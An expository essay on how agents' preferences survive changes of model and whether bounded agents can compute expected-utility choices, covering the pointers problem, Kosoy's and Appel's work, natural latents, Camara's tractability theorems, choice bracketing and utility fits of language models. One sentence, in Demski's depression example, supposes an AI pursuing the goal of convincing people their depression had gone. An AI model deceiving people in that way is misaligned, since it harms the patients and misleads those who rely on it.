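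Suppose an operation cures medicated dogs 75 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves them ill. A keeper who values health at 1, illness at 0 and a medicated life at 0.7 will choose the operation, because its expected value is 0.75. That would be a bad mistake if the dog's comfort is what matters and a medicated life is worth 0.95. The old utility function can't be used to tell whether 0.7 or 0.95 is right, because the old model didn't distinguish comfort from healthy kidneys.

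### The pointers problem

It would help to know what the old health variable stood for. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth gives this question its name because latent variables feel like pointers to real objects to the agent that uses them. The problem is to work out which things in the world, or which variables in another model, correspond to a given latent variable, and what "correspond" means.

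Some variables in a person's model don't correspond to anything in the world. People have concepts of ghosts and perpetual motion machines, for example. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy that wish. Other variables do seem to correspond to something. An alien with a very different model could still notice that trees are a repeating pattern, and that examining one tree gives information about others.

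The problem is most pressing when one agent acts for another. A helper that uses your model inherits its mistakes, but a better model may contain nothing that your preferences refer to. The helper can't always solve this by asking you to rank its possible actions, because your model may be unable to represent some of them, just as a premodern thinker's model could not have represented genetic engineering.

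In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski imagined someone whose whole morality, including honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives, rests on keeping ancestral ghosts happy. Learning that there are no ghosts would leave this person unsure what to value, even though there would be no ghosts to be unhappy. They could keep the rules without the explanation, drop everything they had justified by ghosts and be left with pleasures such as dancing, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. A good enough model of the person might predict their reaction, but the person wouldn't trust that reaction to be right.

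Demski's other example is depression, which many psychologists regard as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single hidden cause. An AI that modelled every symptom but had no variable for depression might be very good at treating it. But it might adopt the goal of convincing people that their depression had gone.

Wentworth looks for a faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may not be one, and that the AI should then recognise the failure instead of settling for the best translation available. He proposes that people judge, by their own standards, whether the AI's estimates track what they care about, as a patient might trust a brilliant psychiatrist's diagnosis over their own. The keeper could test a new model in this way before discarding the old one. The keeper most needs this test for medicated dogs, but it would be least useful there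 because the old concept of "well" is vague about them.

### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

Another strategy is to define preferences that apply to every model from the start. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents whose reward depends on a state they may not observe. Some of these rewards are impossible to pursue. In Kosoy's example, one action leads to a state with reward 1 and another to a state with reward 0, but the agent doesn't know which action leads to which state and sees the same thing in both. An agent that knew would get 1 at every step, while this one can expect only 1/2, however long it tries. Kosoy compares this with caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition has no effect on anything. Caring about people in Africa is different, because one could find out how they are.

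Kosoy therefore replaces a model's states with "instrumental states". An instrumental state specifies the probability of every input after every possible sequence of actions and inputs. If two states give the same probabilities whatever the agent does, they count as one. A reward function R on these states must be continuous, and it must satisfy

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p·R(μ) + (1 − p)·R(ν)

for any states μ and ν and any probability p, because no observation could distinguish the mixed state from a lottery between μ and ν.

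Kosoy proves that these are exactly the reward functions that an experiment can estimate. For each one, an agent can follow a course of action that is sure to end, and score the results so that the average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. A single run may be misleading, and the experiment may destroy what it measures. In Kosoy's example, a machine makes paperclips inside a box, and opening the shutter to look at them ruins them.

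Every model predicts inputs, so each of the model's states corresponds to an instrumental state, and the reward function applies to a new model immediately. Kosoy also proves that an agent can learn to do well if it sees a label for its current state, can recover from any mistake, and runs experiments with a bounded average length. It need not know what the state is worth. The agent's loss is measured against an agent that knew the environment from the start. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the bound on the average loss per step falls tenfold when the agent looks a thousand times as far ahead.

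The difficulty is now in writing the reward function. Suppose the keeper can either look at a dog or test its blood, and that these probabilities describe each state completely:

| State | Looks fine | Clean blood test | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ill | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Medicated | 0.9 | 0.2 | ? |

A medicated dog is worth 1 if the reward function puts all its weight on looks, 0 if it puts all its weight on the blood test, and 0.5 if it weights them equally. All three functions satisfy Kosoy's equation and agree about the old states. Kosoy suggested that one could choose the extension with the shortest program, but a short program is no evidence of what the keeper wanted. She saw no reason to expect de Blanc's translations to satisfy the equation.

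These rewards also exclude some reasonable preferences about what happens after the agent's death. If a dead agent receives only blank inputs, every world that follows its death is the same instrumental state. A robot bodyguard then can't prefer a death that saves its client over one that doesn't.

### Preferences about computations

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy's later work with Alexander Appel, gives all models another common vocabulary by defining preferences on the computations that the universe runs. Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the "infra-Bayesian" part is for agents that cannot assume their model class is well-specified. Such an agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each policy by the worst case in the set.

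Each hypothesis has its own physical states, which might be particles in one and fields in another, but all the hypotheses share a list of programs. An assignment gives every program on the list an output, and α is the set of assignments that the physical facts don't rule out. A program is running if every assignment in α gives it the same output. For example, once someone has worked out 7 × 9 on a calculator, α contains only assignments in which the answer is 63.

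The bridge transform turns beliefs about outputs and physical states into beliefs that also cover the set α. It includes every belief for which the assignment y lies in α and replacing y with other members of α never produces a belief about outputs and physics that the agent had already ruled out.

Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. A lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that in a case like this, the probability that the program is not running is at most 1 − (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3. If the lamp lit equally often either way, the program might not be running.

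The agent then discards the physical states and keeps y and α, which have the same meaning under every hypothesis. A utility function defined on these remains defined after any change in physics. To want diamonds, an agent has to care about simulations of the physics its designer used to define diamonds. The keeper would likewise need a program that defines a healthy dog, and whether medicated dogs counted would depend on how the designer wrote it.

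The theory's main drawback is its monotonicity principle, under which the agent acts as though running more programs could never make things worse. This follows because the agent prepares for the worst case and the bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, since a closer look at the world could still reveal it.

Suppose the keeper assigns a loss of 10 to a world that contains a dog in constant pain, and 0 to the same world without the dog. It can't rule out that the dog's program is also running in the second world, so it has to count the loss there as 10 too. The keeper then has no reason to prevent such a dog from being created. Kosoy and Appel prove that adjusting a loss function in this way never changes its expected value, so the agent can't avoid the principle by choosing a different loss function.

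It follows that the universe's destruction is always the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world is never bad overall. A selfish agent would regard its own death as the worst outcome and never object to extra copies of itself. Kosoy and Appel find this odd, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They suggest that people may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that we should accept the consequences. In a later comment, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

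*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle with a new bridge transform that starts from the beliefs under which the fewest possible programs are running. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix but expected it to interfere with learning, because describing the world in more detail would no longer always narrow the agent's beliefs.

### Variables that any suitable model can recover

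A preference might survive a change of model without special precautions if the new model were bound to contain its latent variable in some form. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves under what conditions this is guaranteed. In its setup, Alice and Bob have different models that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model has a latent variable that accounts for the whole connection between the observations, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value, a condition called mediation. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever mediating variable he uses.

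She can be sure if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. In the exact case, the proof is short:

1. Suppose Alice's variable satisfies redundancy, so it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Fix the value of Bob's variable. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, but f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are still always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies, so Bob's variable determines Alice's.
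2. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. He could also use X₂. If Alice's variable has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it has to be a function of each observation alone.

The temperature of a gas is roughly a natural latent. You can measure it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and given the temperature, the details of distant portions are nearly independent of each other.

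The theorem also holds approximately. If each observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, and Bob's variable mediates perfectly, then Bob's variable leaves at most 2ε bits. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Anyone whose model contains the coin's bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

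For the keeper, the guarantee is often weak. Suppose half the dogs are well, and that footage and a blood test each identify a dog's condition with 90 per cent accuracy. Each leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the bound is 0.94 bits, hardly better than the 1 bit that remains with no observations. At 99 per cent accuracy, the bound is a more useful 0.16 bits. If the disease never shows on camera, footage doesn't help, and the keeper would need a different pair of observations, such as two separate blood tests.

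The theorem also requires both models to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. The change from Newtonian gravity to general relativity nearly meets this requirement in ordinary conditions, where the two theories' predictions are almost identical. But the theorem doesn't apply when a keeper adopts a new model because the old one was wrong about X₁ or X₂. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, so the agents still have to find it.

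### Growing awareness

Decision theorists have studied a related change, in which an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered. Bayes's rule can't assign the new possibility a probability, because it only redistributes probability among the possibilities the agent already recognises, whose probabilities already add up to 1.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep the same relative probabilities when a new one is added. Suppose the keeper thought a dog had an 80 per cent chance of being well and a 20 per cent chance of being ill, and now adds "medicated" at 25 per cent. The other two fall to 60 and 15 per cent, still a ratio of 4 to 1. If the keeper later ruled out "medicated", Bayes's rule would return them to 80 and 20 per cent.

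Karni and Vierø's theory also preserves the agent's ranking of lotteries over the old consequences, so the old utilities carry over. But it doesn't determine how probable or how good the new possibility is, so the keeper would have to get the 25 per cent and the 0.7 from outside the theory.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house when your partner was supposed to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to the two simply being friends, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has changed.

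The same can happen in the kennel. If the keeper used to mistake 70 per cent of medicated dogs for well dogs and the rest for ill dogs, then 17.5 of the 25 percentage points should come from "well" and 7.5 from "ill".

| | Well | Ill | Medicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 80% | 20% | not considered |
| Reverse Bayesianism | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Correcting the earlier mistakes | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

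The last row also gives an argument for the inherited utility of 0.7, which leaves a dog's expected utility unchanged. It was 0.8 before the discovery and is 0.625 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.8 afterwards, so adding the new category is neither good nor bad news in itself. But a keeper that cared about kidneys might reasonably think it bad news that so many of its apparently healthy dogs had kidney disease.

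### Whether propositions or world-states escape

A change in an agent's model can cause problems even for a ranking of complete worlds. The possible worlds stay the same, but the agent has to describe them in some vocabulary to use the ranking, so learning can affect more than which world it thinks it is in. In the view Demski calls "reductive utility", that vocabulary is physics, and a beauty-detector built for quarks has to be rewritten if the world turns out to be made of something else. Kosoy, reviewing *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, agreed that this is a real problem for the view. Russell and Subramanian take the utility function out of the agent, but the designer then faces the same problem, because the designer's model can also change.

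Propositions have an advantage here. A keeper that values "the dogs are well" directly, without defining it in terms of quarks or blood chemistry, can keep that proposition when its physics changes. But it still has to decide what the proposition covers, and Jeffrey and Bolker's averaging rule gives only limited help. Of every 1,000 dogs, the keeper would once have called 800 well, and it now knows that 625 of these are healthy and 175 are medicated. If "well" in the old sense is still worth 1, the rule requires

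[625·u(healthy) + 175·u(medicated)] / 800 = 1.

A healthy dog and a medicated dog could both be worth 1, or the healthy dog could be worth 1.07 and the medicated one 0.75. To choose between these valuations, the keeper needs a preference about medicated dogs, which it did not have when it thought every dog was either well or ill.

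## Whether a bounded agent can compute expected-utility choices

Even if the keeper has decided what it thinks of medicated dogs and has an accurate model of the kennel, it still has to find the best of its options, and there may be too many to check. When it compared calling the vet tonight with waiting, it could ignore 999,997 of its million dogs because its utility was a sum with one term for each dog. A keeper that cared only about its unhappiest dog could not have ignored the others. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) proves a general version of this contrast. If a famous conjecture about computers is true, then for a large class of utility functions, an agent can reliably find the best option in a reasonable time only if its utility is a sum.

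### Decisions with many parts

In Camara's model, an outcome is a list of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). For an investor, xᵢ might be the income from asset i. For a shopper, it might be the quantity of product i. The agent makes a separate choice for each component, and each option is a lottery over that component's values. The lotteries can be correlated, as when an economic slump reduces the income from several assets.

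An expected-utility problem can have a short description and an enormous number of possible solutions. With n choices, k options for each and m possible chance outcomes, the description's length is roughly proportional to n × m × k, but there are kⁿ combinations of options.

Camara treats the agent as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Its choices are tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the description (polynomial time). This standard is generous, since it admits a program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, which would be useless in practice. The agent's choices are rational if they maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function, whether or not the agent has that function in mind.

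Both conditions apply to how the agent chooses across all possible problems, because for any single problem a program could store the best answer in advance.

### A rota for three vets

Suppose a dog will fall ill on one of six equally likely nights, and each of three vets offers the keeper a choice of two rotas.

| | Rota 1 | Rota 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vet A | Mon, Tue, Wed | Fri, Sat |
| Vet B | Mon, Wed, Thu | Fri |
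| Vet C | Tue, Thu | Sat |

The keeper needs only one vet and doesn't mind which, so its utility is 1 if at least one vet is on duty that night and 0 otherwise. In Camara's notation, xᵢ is 1 if vet i is on duty and 0 otherwise, and u(x) is the largest of the xᵢ. Camara's own example uses pieces of fruit, of which the agent can eat only one before the rest spoil.

If the keeper considers each vet separately, it will choose rota 1 every time, because that rota has more nights. It will then have a vet from Monday to Thursday but none on Friday or Saturday, so its expected utility will be 4/6. The best plan puts vet A on rota 2 and the others on rota 1, which covers all six nights. The keeper can find this plan by checking eight combinations, but with 300 vets there would be 2³⁰⁰ to check.

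Each night appears in exactly two rotas. Monday, for example, has a vet if A works rota 1 or B works rota 1. The keeper is therefore solving a case of MAX 2-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many "this or that" conditions on a list as possible. Conversely, one can turn any MAX 2-SAT problem into a rota problem, with a vet for each variable and a night for each condition, so a keeper that always found the best rotas quickly could solve every MAX 2-SAT problem quickly.

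Most computer scientists doubt that any program can solve MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. MAX 2-SAT is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists thought P and NP are different.

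An NP-hard problem can still have easy cases. There is a fast method for checking whether any plan covers every night, and in this example such a plan exists. The problem is hard when no plan covers every night and the keeper has to leave as few gaps as possible.

### Why the investor has to be risk-neutral

Camara's Theorem 1 extends this result from "at least one" to every symmetric utility function, meaning one that stays the same when components swap places. If P ≠ NP, an agent whose choices are rational, tractable and symmetric must have a utility function of the form

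u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

Conversely, if utility has this form and f is easy to compute, the agent can make the best choices by considering each component separately. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing.

A symmetric utility function is a sum of this kind exactly when

u(a, a) + u(b, b) = u(a, b) + u(b, a)

for all values a and b of two components, with the others held constant. Camara proves that if the equation ever fails, someone could use the agent's choices to solve MAX 2-SAT or the equally hard problem of satisfying as few conditions as possible. The keeper that cares only about its unhappiest dog fails this test. If xᵢ is dog i's unhappiness on a scale from 0 to 1, and utility is minus the largest xᵢ, then with a = 1 and b = 0 the left side is −1 + 0 = −1 and the right side is −1 − 1 = −2.

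Now take an investor who cares only about total income, so that u(x) = f(x₁ + x₂ + …). The equation becomes f(2a) + f(2b) = 2f(a + b), or

½·f(2a) + ½·f(2b) = f(a + b).

The left side is the expected utility of an even chance of 2a or 2b, and the right side is the utility of getting their average for certain. The investor has to be risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between the two whatever the amounts. An investor whose utility is the square root of total income is not risk-neutral, because an even chance of 2 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.71, while a certain 1 has a utility of 1.

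An investor could remain cautious and keep the choice tractable by valuing the income from each asset separately instead of the total. If utility is √x₁ + √x₂ + …, where xᵢ is the income from asset i, then receiving 0.5 from each of two assets is worth 1.41, while receiving 1 from a single asset is worth only 1. The investor now cares about where the money comes from, even when the total is the same. The axioms also allow an agent to be cautious about total income, so in this case a limit on computing time rules out preferences that coherence permits.

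### When some decisions depend on others

Theorems 2 and 3 drop the assumption of symmetry. In one of Camara's examples, someone chooses a city to live in and then how much to buy of various products. Snow boots are worth more in Chicago than in Los Angeles, so utility is not a plain sum. But for any given city, each product contributes its own term:

u(x) = u₂(x₁, x₂) + u₃(x₁, x₃) + u₄(x₁, x₄) + …,

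where x₁ is the city. The agent can plan the best purchases for each city, one product at a time, and then compare the cities. With two cities and 20 products to buy or not buy, this takes 80 small evaluations and one comparison, while a search of all combinations would cover 2²¹, or about 2.1 million.

Camara calls this method dynamic choice bracketing. The agent makes its decisions in a set order, and its plan for each one depends on only a few later decisions.

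The method works if not too many decisions are entangled. Consider a graph with a dot for each component, where a line joins two dots if utility doesn't split into a part for each of them when the rest stay constant. The measure of entanglement is the graph's Hadwiger number, which is the largest number of dots that can remain after deleting dots, or merging dots that a line joins, until every remaining dot is joined to every other. In the city example, lines join the city to every product but no line joins two products, so the Hadwiger number is 2, however many products there are.

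A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The logarithm matters because a search through d interdependent two-way decisions can take 2ᵈ steps, which is only n steps when d is log₂ n.

Theorem 3 states that an agent with a Hadwiger separable utility function that is easy to compute can find the best choices in polynomial time by dynamic bracketing. The agent may need "advice", which is extra information of moderate length that depends only on the size of the problem. Theorem 2 states the converse, that an agent with any other utility function can't always find the best choices in polynomial time, even with advice. Theorem 2 relies on a conjecture that is stronger than P ≠ NP and is now known to be false.

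### Three properties that conflict

An agent whose goal is not separable could settle for choices that are nearly as good as the best. For example, a rule for choosing might guarantee some fixed share of the best possible expected payoff, such as half, however many decisions there are. By Theorem 4, if another unproved conjecture is true, there are goals for which no rule can offer such a guarantee while being both rational and tractable. Camara calls this a trilemma because an agent can have any two of the three properties.

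The square root of total income is one such goal. Suppose an investor has 100 decisions to make, each between a "crowd" share and a "loner" share, and the economy has 102 equally likely outcomes. All the crowd shares pay 1 in the same two outcomes, and each loner share pays 1 in a single outcome of its own.

| Method | Shares chosen | Expected square root of income |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow bracketing | 100 crowd | 2/102 × √100 = 0.20 |
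| Always the loner | 100 loner | 100/102 × 1 = 0.98 |
| Greedy | 1 crowd, 99 loner | 101/102 × 1 = 0.99 |

A crowd share is twice as likely to pay as a loner share, so a narrow bracketer, who considers each decision separately, always picks crowd shares. The greedy method also makes one decision at a time, but it takes account of the shares already picked and treats later shares as paying nothing. It starts with a crowd share too. A second crowd share would raise the square root of income from 1 to 1.41 in two cases, for an expected gain of 0.83/102, while a loner share would add 1/102, so the method picks loner shares from then on. In this example, that gives the highest possible expected utility. The narrow bracketer gets about a fifth as much, and with 10,000 decisions would get only a fiftieth as much.

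Camara proves that the greedy method achieves at least half of the best payoff if the goal has diminishing returns and more income never makes things worse. But the greedy method's choices don't maximise any continuous utility function, so they are not rational in the axioms' sense. For goals of this kind, an agent can also run the greedy method alongside any rational and tractable method and take the better result. This combined method never does worse than the rational one and sometimes does better, but it also violates the axioms.

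In this example, the agent that satisfies the axioms wastes four-fifths of what it could have had, even though coherence arguments are meant to show that violating the axioms is wasteful. But Camara's comparison covers one set of decisions at a time, so it doesn't show whether someone could exploit the greedy agent through a series of trades.

### What the 2026 refutation changed

| Result | What it assumes | Status in late 2026 |
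|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | P ≠ NP | open |
| Theorem 2 | the non-uniform exponential-time hypothesis | false |
| Theorem 3 | no conjecture | proved |
| Theorem 4 | NP is not contained in P/poly | open |

P/poly is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each link three of them with "or". The exponential-time hypothesis is that solving it takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent proportional to n × log log n / √(log n), which falls below any fixed fraction of n as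 n grows. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation, which one of the company's internal models discovered.

Theorem 2 relies on the "non-uniform" form of the hypothesis, under which advice doesn't help either. An algorithm that is fast enough without advice refutes both forms. Camara's 2023 summary, *Tractable Choice*, still relied on the non-uniform form, so Theorem 2 now has no proof, although nobody has shown it false.

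A weaker version still holds, because Camara also proves that if the Hadwiger number grows as fast as some fixed power of n, such as √n, a tractable agent could solve MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time with advice. That is impossible if NP is not contained in P/poly. On this assumption, a utility function that entangles √n components is still intractable, but one that entangles (log n)² components might not be. The new algorithm doesn't make the second kind tractable, because its running time on (log n)² variables still grows faster than any power of n.

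Theorem 4 also still holds, but its 2021 proof needs a repair because it uses the logarithmic limit on the Hadwiger number from Theorem 2. The weaker limit is enough to show that the share of the best payoff a rational and tractable agent can guarantee shrinks to zero, though perhaps more slowly.

The refutation leaves Theorem 2 without a proof, but it makes no difference to what a physical agent can compute. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No agent could store a larger input, because Lloyd estimates the universe's capacity at 10⁹⁰ bits, or about 2²⁹⁹.

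P ≠ NP could also turn out to be false. Two other widely trusted conjectures about running times were disproved in the same month, one about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and the other about finding all the shortest routes in a network. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes an older note on why P ≠ NP has better support. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP, while each of the other two conjectures was equivalent to claims about only 15 to 20 known problems. This supports P ≠ NP but doesn't prove it. People also believed all these conjectures because many had looked for faster methods and failed, but that is now weaker evidence.

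### Hard cases and ordinary ones

A common objection to results like Camara's is that they concern the worst case. A program might solve 99 per cent of problems in a minute and take a year over the rest. Camara replies in *Tractable Choice* that an agent using such a program could stop after a minute and settle for something worse in the remaining 1 per cent. This would be sensible but not rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which requires the best choice every time. Camara concludes that anyone who makes the objection should want a more flexible definition of rationality.

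That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it also limits what the theorem implies. An agent that makes the best choice 99 per cent of the time is not exactly an expected-utility maximiser, yet the theory still predicts almost everything it does.

Real problems may also be small, like the choice between eight combinations of rotas, or have a structure that makes them easier to solve. Camara's investor makes all-or-nothing choices. A risk-averse investor who can divide money between shares in any proportion has an easier problem, because any portfolio that can't be improved by a small change is the best overall, and standard methods can find it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Camara accepts that the problems relevant to a particular model might all be easy. But if we know that an agent fails to optimise in some problems, we need a reason to assume that it optimises in the ones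 we care about.

Software works well on many problems that are hard in theory. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use. He also asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do.

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, are less reassuring. They argue that Savage's theory is intractable in many, if not most, decisions, because real decisions often contain something like the knapsack problem. In their example there are ten items, with these values and weights:

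| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The aim is to pack the most value without exceeding a weight of 265. An obvious method is to start with the items that have the most value for their weight. This packs items 1 to 5, worth 322, and then nothing else fits. The best solution is items 2, 5 and 8, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375.

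Economists often say that people need only behave as if they maximised expected utility. Bossaerts and colleagues reply that someone whose choices always match the solution to a hard problem must have solved it somehow. Camara responds similarly to the objection that people are not Turing machines. If people could reliably make choices that are intractable for a program, we could use their choices to solve MAX 2-SAT.

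Their evidence comes from an experiment in which people had up to five minutes to solve knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items. The researchers graded each problem by how many items a person must pack correctly before the obvious method completes the best solution, which is three in the example above. About 77 per cent of participants solved the problems graded zero, and about 7 per cent solved those graded four. People spent more effort on the harder problems but still did worse on them. Bossaerts (2026) reviews two decades of such research in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* and reports that people don't seem to decide in advance how much effort a hard problem deserves.

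This is good evidence that difficulty for computers predicts difficulty for people, but it doesn't show that people's ordinary decisions are hard. Bossaerts and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about which cases people meet in everyday life, though many of the real cases researchers have studied were hard. The knapsack problem is also one of the easier NP-hard problems, because a program can get within any chosen percentage of the best value in polynomial time.

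Another of their arguments is weaker. They say that someone choosing from the 1,024 subsets of ten goods might have to make about 102 million comparisons to satisfy the completeness axiom. But 1,024 subsets form only 523,776 pairs, and an agent that can calculate a number for each subset doesn't need to store or compare the pairs.

### How people bracket their choices

If people can't optimise over all their decisions together, they might bracket them as Camara's theorems suggest. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people two decisions to make at the same time:

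- A sure gain of $240 (A), or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000 (B).
- A sure loss of $750 (C), or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 (D).

Seventy-three per cent of participants chose A and D. Together these give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. B and C together give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is better in both cases. When people saw the two combinations written out, all chose the second.

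This shows that most people didn't combine the decisions, but it doesn't show what they did instead. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) describes three experiments designed to find out. Participants divided money between risky investments, shared money with other people, or shopped for imaginary goods whose value the researchers had fixed. Each task had several parts, and only the overall result counted. A narrow bracketer would choose the best option in each part, while a broad bracketer would choose the best overall result.

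Across the three experiments, the choices of 40 to 43 per cent of participants fitted narrow bracketing, those of at most 15 per cent fitted broad bracketing, and those of about half fitted neither, even with some allowance for mistakes. Ellis and Freeman then tested which model described each person best, adjusting for how wide a range of behaviour each model allows. Narrow bracketing was best for 73 per cent, broad bracketing for 14 per cent, and a mixture of the two for 5 per cent. The method left about 9 per cent unclassified.

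These results are evidence that people bracket, but not that they do so because combining decisions is computationally hard. Tversky and Kahneman's problem has only four combinations, which take simple addition to work out. People may have a general habit of bracketing because it saves effort in larger problems, or it may not occur to them to combine the decisions. Ellis and Freeman did not try to separate these explanations.

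Narrow bracketing also makes people's preferences harder to infer from their choices. Someone who chooses A and D seems to be ranking partial states, namely the outcomes of each decision taken separately, although they would prefer the other combination if they saw both totals. Their choices alone don't show whether they care about the separate outcomes or care about the total and failed to work it out.

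### Worlds that could not exist

A bounded agent could treat the answer to a calculation as uncertain. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines a choice between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise contains $200. If the digit is not 1, the box contains $200 in every consistent description of the world, so an agent that satisfies Savage's axioms has to treat the box as a sure $200. A person who doesn't know the digit might reasonably take the $100.

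Lipman represents this person by adding "impossible worlds" in which the box is empty, even though mathematics rules them out. Adding every inconsistent description would force the agent to rank a vast number of strange acts, so Lipman starts from the agent's preferences after each piece of information and adds only the worlds needed to explain them. Suppose the keeper learns that a dog weighs 24 kilograms and needs 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram. If the keeper would act differently after also being told that the dose is 360 milligrams, it had not worked out the dose. Its worlds must then include one with the same weight and rate but a different dose.

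Lipman proves that under fairly weak conditions, the agent's preferences fit expected utility over this enlarged set of worlds. These worlds describe how the agent connects pieces of information, and some of them are impossible, so they are closer to an internal model than to a list of ways the universe might be. The representation doesn't explain how the agent makes its choices, so Camara's hardness results still apply.

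One of Lipman's conditions excludes many bounded agents. It requires that if an agent learns at least as much from one piece of information as from a second, and at least as much from the second as from a third, it learns at least as much from the first as from the third. Suppose each tablet contains 120 milligrams and the keeper has time for only one calculation. It can work out the dose from the weight and the rate, or work out from the dose that the dog needs three tablets, but it can't get from the weight and the rate to the number of tablets. Lipman acknowledges that the theory does not cover an agent that runs out of time in this way.

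## What experiments on language models show about their preferences

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It is a bounded agent, and it can answer far more questions in an experiment than any person could, so researchers can test directly whether its choices fit a utility function. It has been harder to find out whether that function assigns value to complete world-states, partial descriptions or internal models.

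### Fitting utilities to forced choices

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models, including GPT-4o, two descriptions at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answers A and B. They usually asked each model every question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

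They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome x varies from one answer to the next around a mean μₓ with variance σₓ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve up to that point. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. When the fitted means also predict choices that the researchers held back, the choices look like the output of one noisy ranking.

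The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, which violates transitivity. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples. But many triples are easy to rank consistently, because the outcomes range from a gift of $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth. A model could therefore avoid nearly all cycles and still be erratic about outcomes of similar value.

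Mazeika and colleagues also offered lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning. Jeffrey and Bolker's averaging rule requires this of an agent that ranks propositions.

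The utilities were worse at predicting answers that the models gave in their own words. On questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60 per cent of the time.
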